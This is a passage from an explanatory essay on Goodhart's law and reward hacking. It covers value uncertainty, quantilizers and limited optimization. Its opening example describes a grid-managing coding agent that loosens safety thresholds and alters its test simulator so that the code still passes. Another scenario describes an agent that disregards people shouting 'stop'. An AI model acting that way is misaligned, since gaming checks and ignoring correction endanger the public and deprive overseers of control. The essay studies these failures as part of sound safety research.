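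Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The agent may understand the grid perfectly and know that it has made a catastrophic blackout more likely.

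#### Where the agent's uncertainty disappears

One response is to make the agent cautious wherever it is unsure what people want. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening learning updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. The approach works only if the agent's uncertainty is high wherever the proxy reward is far too high.

Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find the exceptions. The agent may have underestimated its uncertainty about T, or it may be rightly certain about T in a region where T differs from μ. He thinks the second becomes more likely as the agent learns. Suppose its developers define T in terms of human brains. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats what people say as evidence about T, so it listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and learns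 exactly what T is, but the developers' definition implies that feeding people heroin is best. When people shout "stop!", the agent learns nothing new about T, so it carries on.

This story illustrates a way to fail but isn't evidence of how often it would happen. The novelty scores in the world-model experiments failed in a related way because the bad plans looked as familiar as the good ones. The errors in those experiments were factual, however.

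Making the agent's uncertainty permanent has its own problems. If nothing can reduce the uncertainty, the agent can't learn about human values from what people say. If the uncertainty is broad enough to cover every possible error in the target, the agent may never act. Developers would then be tempted to turn off its caution in cases that seem safe, and a wide search could exploit mistakes in how they define those cases.

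### Armstrong and Demski on uncertainty about values

Stuart Armstrong (2018) is more optimistic. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that maximizing expected value works well if the agent accounts for everything its designers know, including what they know about their own ignorance.

In his model, people care about 5 known variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, and investing x units in a variable raises it from 0 to √x. Armstrong also makes some variables expensive to raise. Without that complication, the agent's choices are:

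| What the agent maximizes | Each known variable | Each unknown variable |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the 5 known variables | 14.1 | 0 |
| The expected average of all 105 that people care about | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| The expected minimum of those 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximizes only the known variables neglects everything else, as Goodhart's curse predicts. Telling it that people also care about 100 unknown variables helps a little. Scoring outcomes by the minimum across all the variables captures the idea that human value is fragile, meaning that losing any one important thing would ruin the rest. The agent then protects all the variables but achieves much less on the ones it knows about.

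#### Why a mixture might not help

Abram Demski disagrees in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), where he withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional form of Goodhart's law. An agent with the right prior won't be disappointed on average, but a real agent's prior is at best good enough. The usual weaker assumption, called realizability, is that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski doubts that too, because the world is far more complicated than any model inside it, and people may not have a single "true" value function for the agent to discover.

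He also questions why averaging should help. If each candidate value function is somewhat wrong and therefore unsafe to maximize, their weighted average is also somewhat wrong. The average may be more accurate and so withstand more optimization, but he sees no reason to think it would withstand unlimited optimization.

The agent may choose a bad plan even if the true values are among the candidates. Suppose it gives the true values a weight of 40% and two wrong candidates 30% each, and every candidate rates plans on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that is worth 0.5 according to every candidate has an expected value of 0.5. A plan that is worth 0 by the true values and 0.9 by both wrong candidates has an expected value of 0.54, so the agent chooses it. Demski calculates that, in the worst case, the true values need a weight above one half to guarantee that they have any influence. He adds that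 real cases should be better, because plausible candidates would agree about a lot.

#### Steep losses

In a comment on the post, Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if true value is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. If losing a key variable sharply reduces true value, a small weight is enough to protect that variable. Suppose the bad plan in the example were worth −10 by the true values instead of 0. Its expected value would fall to about −3.5, and the agent would reject it if the true values had a weight of at least 4%.

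This is a strong reply to the 50% threshold, but the agent has to know which losses are steep. In Armstrong's model, the agent has a complete list of the variables people might care about, and he acknowledges that producing one would be a challenge. An agent might not know whether people want a variable to be high or low. A wrong guess about what people value can also carry a steep loss, which would lead the agent to reject good plans.

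Demski accepted that extra assumptions could help but was reluctant to make assumptions about resources. He found another idea more promising: all the candidates must fit the same data, so it is hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. But the candidates agree mainly about plans like those in the data. Unusual plans, on which the candidates disagree, greatly outnumber these, so an intensive search for the plan with the highest average score may well select an unusual one.

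Another commenter argued that an agent facing such disagreement would ask people what they want. Demski answered that asking has drawbacks, so at some point the agent will stop and maximize whatever mixture of candidates remains. He mentioned the alternative of multiplying the candidates' values together, with their weights as exponents. A plan that has zero value under even one candidate then scores zero overall.

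Armstrong set out his conditions more fully in *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2019). The agent should combine the candidate values, on comparable scales, instead of maximizing the most likely one. The candidates must include the ideal values, and the agent must not penalize those for being complicated. If the ideal values have diminishing returns, the agent must know this. Armstrong illustrates the last condition with a robot that is 50.1% sure people want it on the left square and 49.9% sure they want it on the right. The robot goes left and stays there forever, but with even slightly diminishing returns it keeps visiting both squares.

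He thought the hardest condition to ensure was that the ideal values were included without a penalty. This is close to Demski's objection, so the two disagree less than it seems. Information about the shape of human values can make an agent much safer, but uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that the agent has the right information.

### Quantilizers

Another response is to limit how hard the agent optimizes, so that errors in the proxy do less damage. The best-known design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

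#### Why the expected harm has a cap

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Selection divides the probability of each action in the top fraction by q and reduces the others to zero (an action on the boundary falls in between). So for every action,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a causes beyond what U takes into account, where h(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

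Σ P(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an action drawn directly from the trusted distribution, or 10 times when q = 10%. This bound holds for every possible h, so nobody has to know what the harm is.

No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher average U. If the cap must hold for every possible harm, including one that only a single action causes, then P(a) can't exceed γ(a)/q for any action. Average U is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as those limits allow, which is what a quantilizer gives them.

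Suppose U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted distribution, and that one in a million trusted actions causes a disaster.

| Fraction q | Average U, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.95 | no guarantee |

Each tenfold reduction in q makes the cap ten times higher but raises U by less than one standard deviation.

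If developers can estimate the average hidden harm, they can also use it to choose q. Suppose the average harm is 0.01 on the scale of U. The average true value is then at least the average U minus 0.01/q, and this lower bound is highest when q is about 2.6%. If the average harm were ten times smaller, the best q would be about 0.3%. Demski finds this appealing because the agent can safely optimize harder when its developers are more certain about the values they gave it.

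In the example with three answers, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks C only 4% of the time, and its answers have an average acceptability of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for best-of-4 sampling. With q = 2%, it always picks C. Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap, because it can make any particular answer at most N times as likely.

#### What the cap costs

A quantilizer limits the probability of a rare brilliant action just as it limits that of a rare disastrous one. Suppose one human-like action in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease. A quantilizer with q = 1% would take such an action at most once in 10 million tries. To take it half the time, q would have to be two in a billion, and the expected harm could then be 500 million times that of the trusted distribution.

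Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If an agent makes six choices with q = 10%, and the harm of each adds to the total, the total is still at most ten times as large as it would be for a person. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of six actions, that combination can be a million times as likely. For example, a long series of ordinary trades could crash a market.

A quantilizer could build a maximizer to do its work for it. MIRI argues that it will rarely do this if such an action is rare in the trusted distribution.

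#### Choosing the distribution

A commenter on Demski's post objected that if you ranked every possible arrangement of Earth's atoms, even the top 1% would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that the distribution should cover actions, not arrangements of atoms. A robot that sends random commands to its motors does not steer the planet into a random state.

Human actions seem a safer choice, but they can have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could multiply the harm by 1/q without increasing the benefits as much. MIRI mentions this as a known weakness.

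Common human mistakes are another problem. If people make some mistake in 1% of their actions and U happens to reward it, a quantilizer with q = 1% may make it every time. Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, therefore assumes that designers will account in the reward for mistakes they often make themselves. That is plausible for mistakes people notice, but less so for others. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

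#### Recent results on limited optimization

Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers, because their proofs imply that testing a proxy before deployment can't exclude every disaster. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which favors limited optimization. Their agent balances a high proxy score against staying close to a harmless starting distribution. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some strength of optimization do better than the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer can provide. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

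A different approach is to let the agent search but watch for signs of trouble. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares extreme, unintended solutions to overfitting and suggests adapting the methods machine learning researchers use against it. This would need a measure of success that the agent isn't optimizing.

In language models, stopping at an intermediate number of answers often works well, as in the reward-model experiments. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that as selection gets stronger, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Mild optimization works best if true reward rises and then falls. If it falls and then rises, stopping early could be the worst choice, and if it falls steadily, the developer should not select by that proxy at all.
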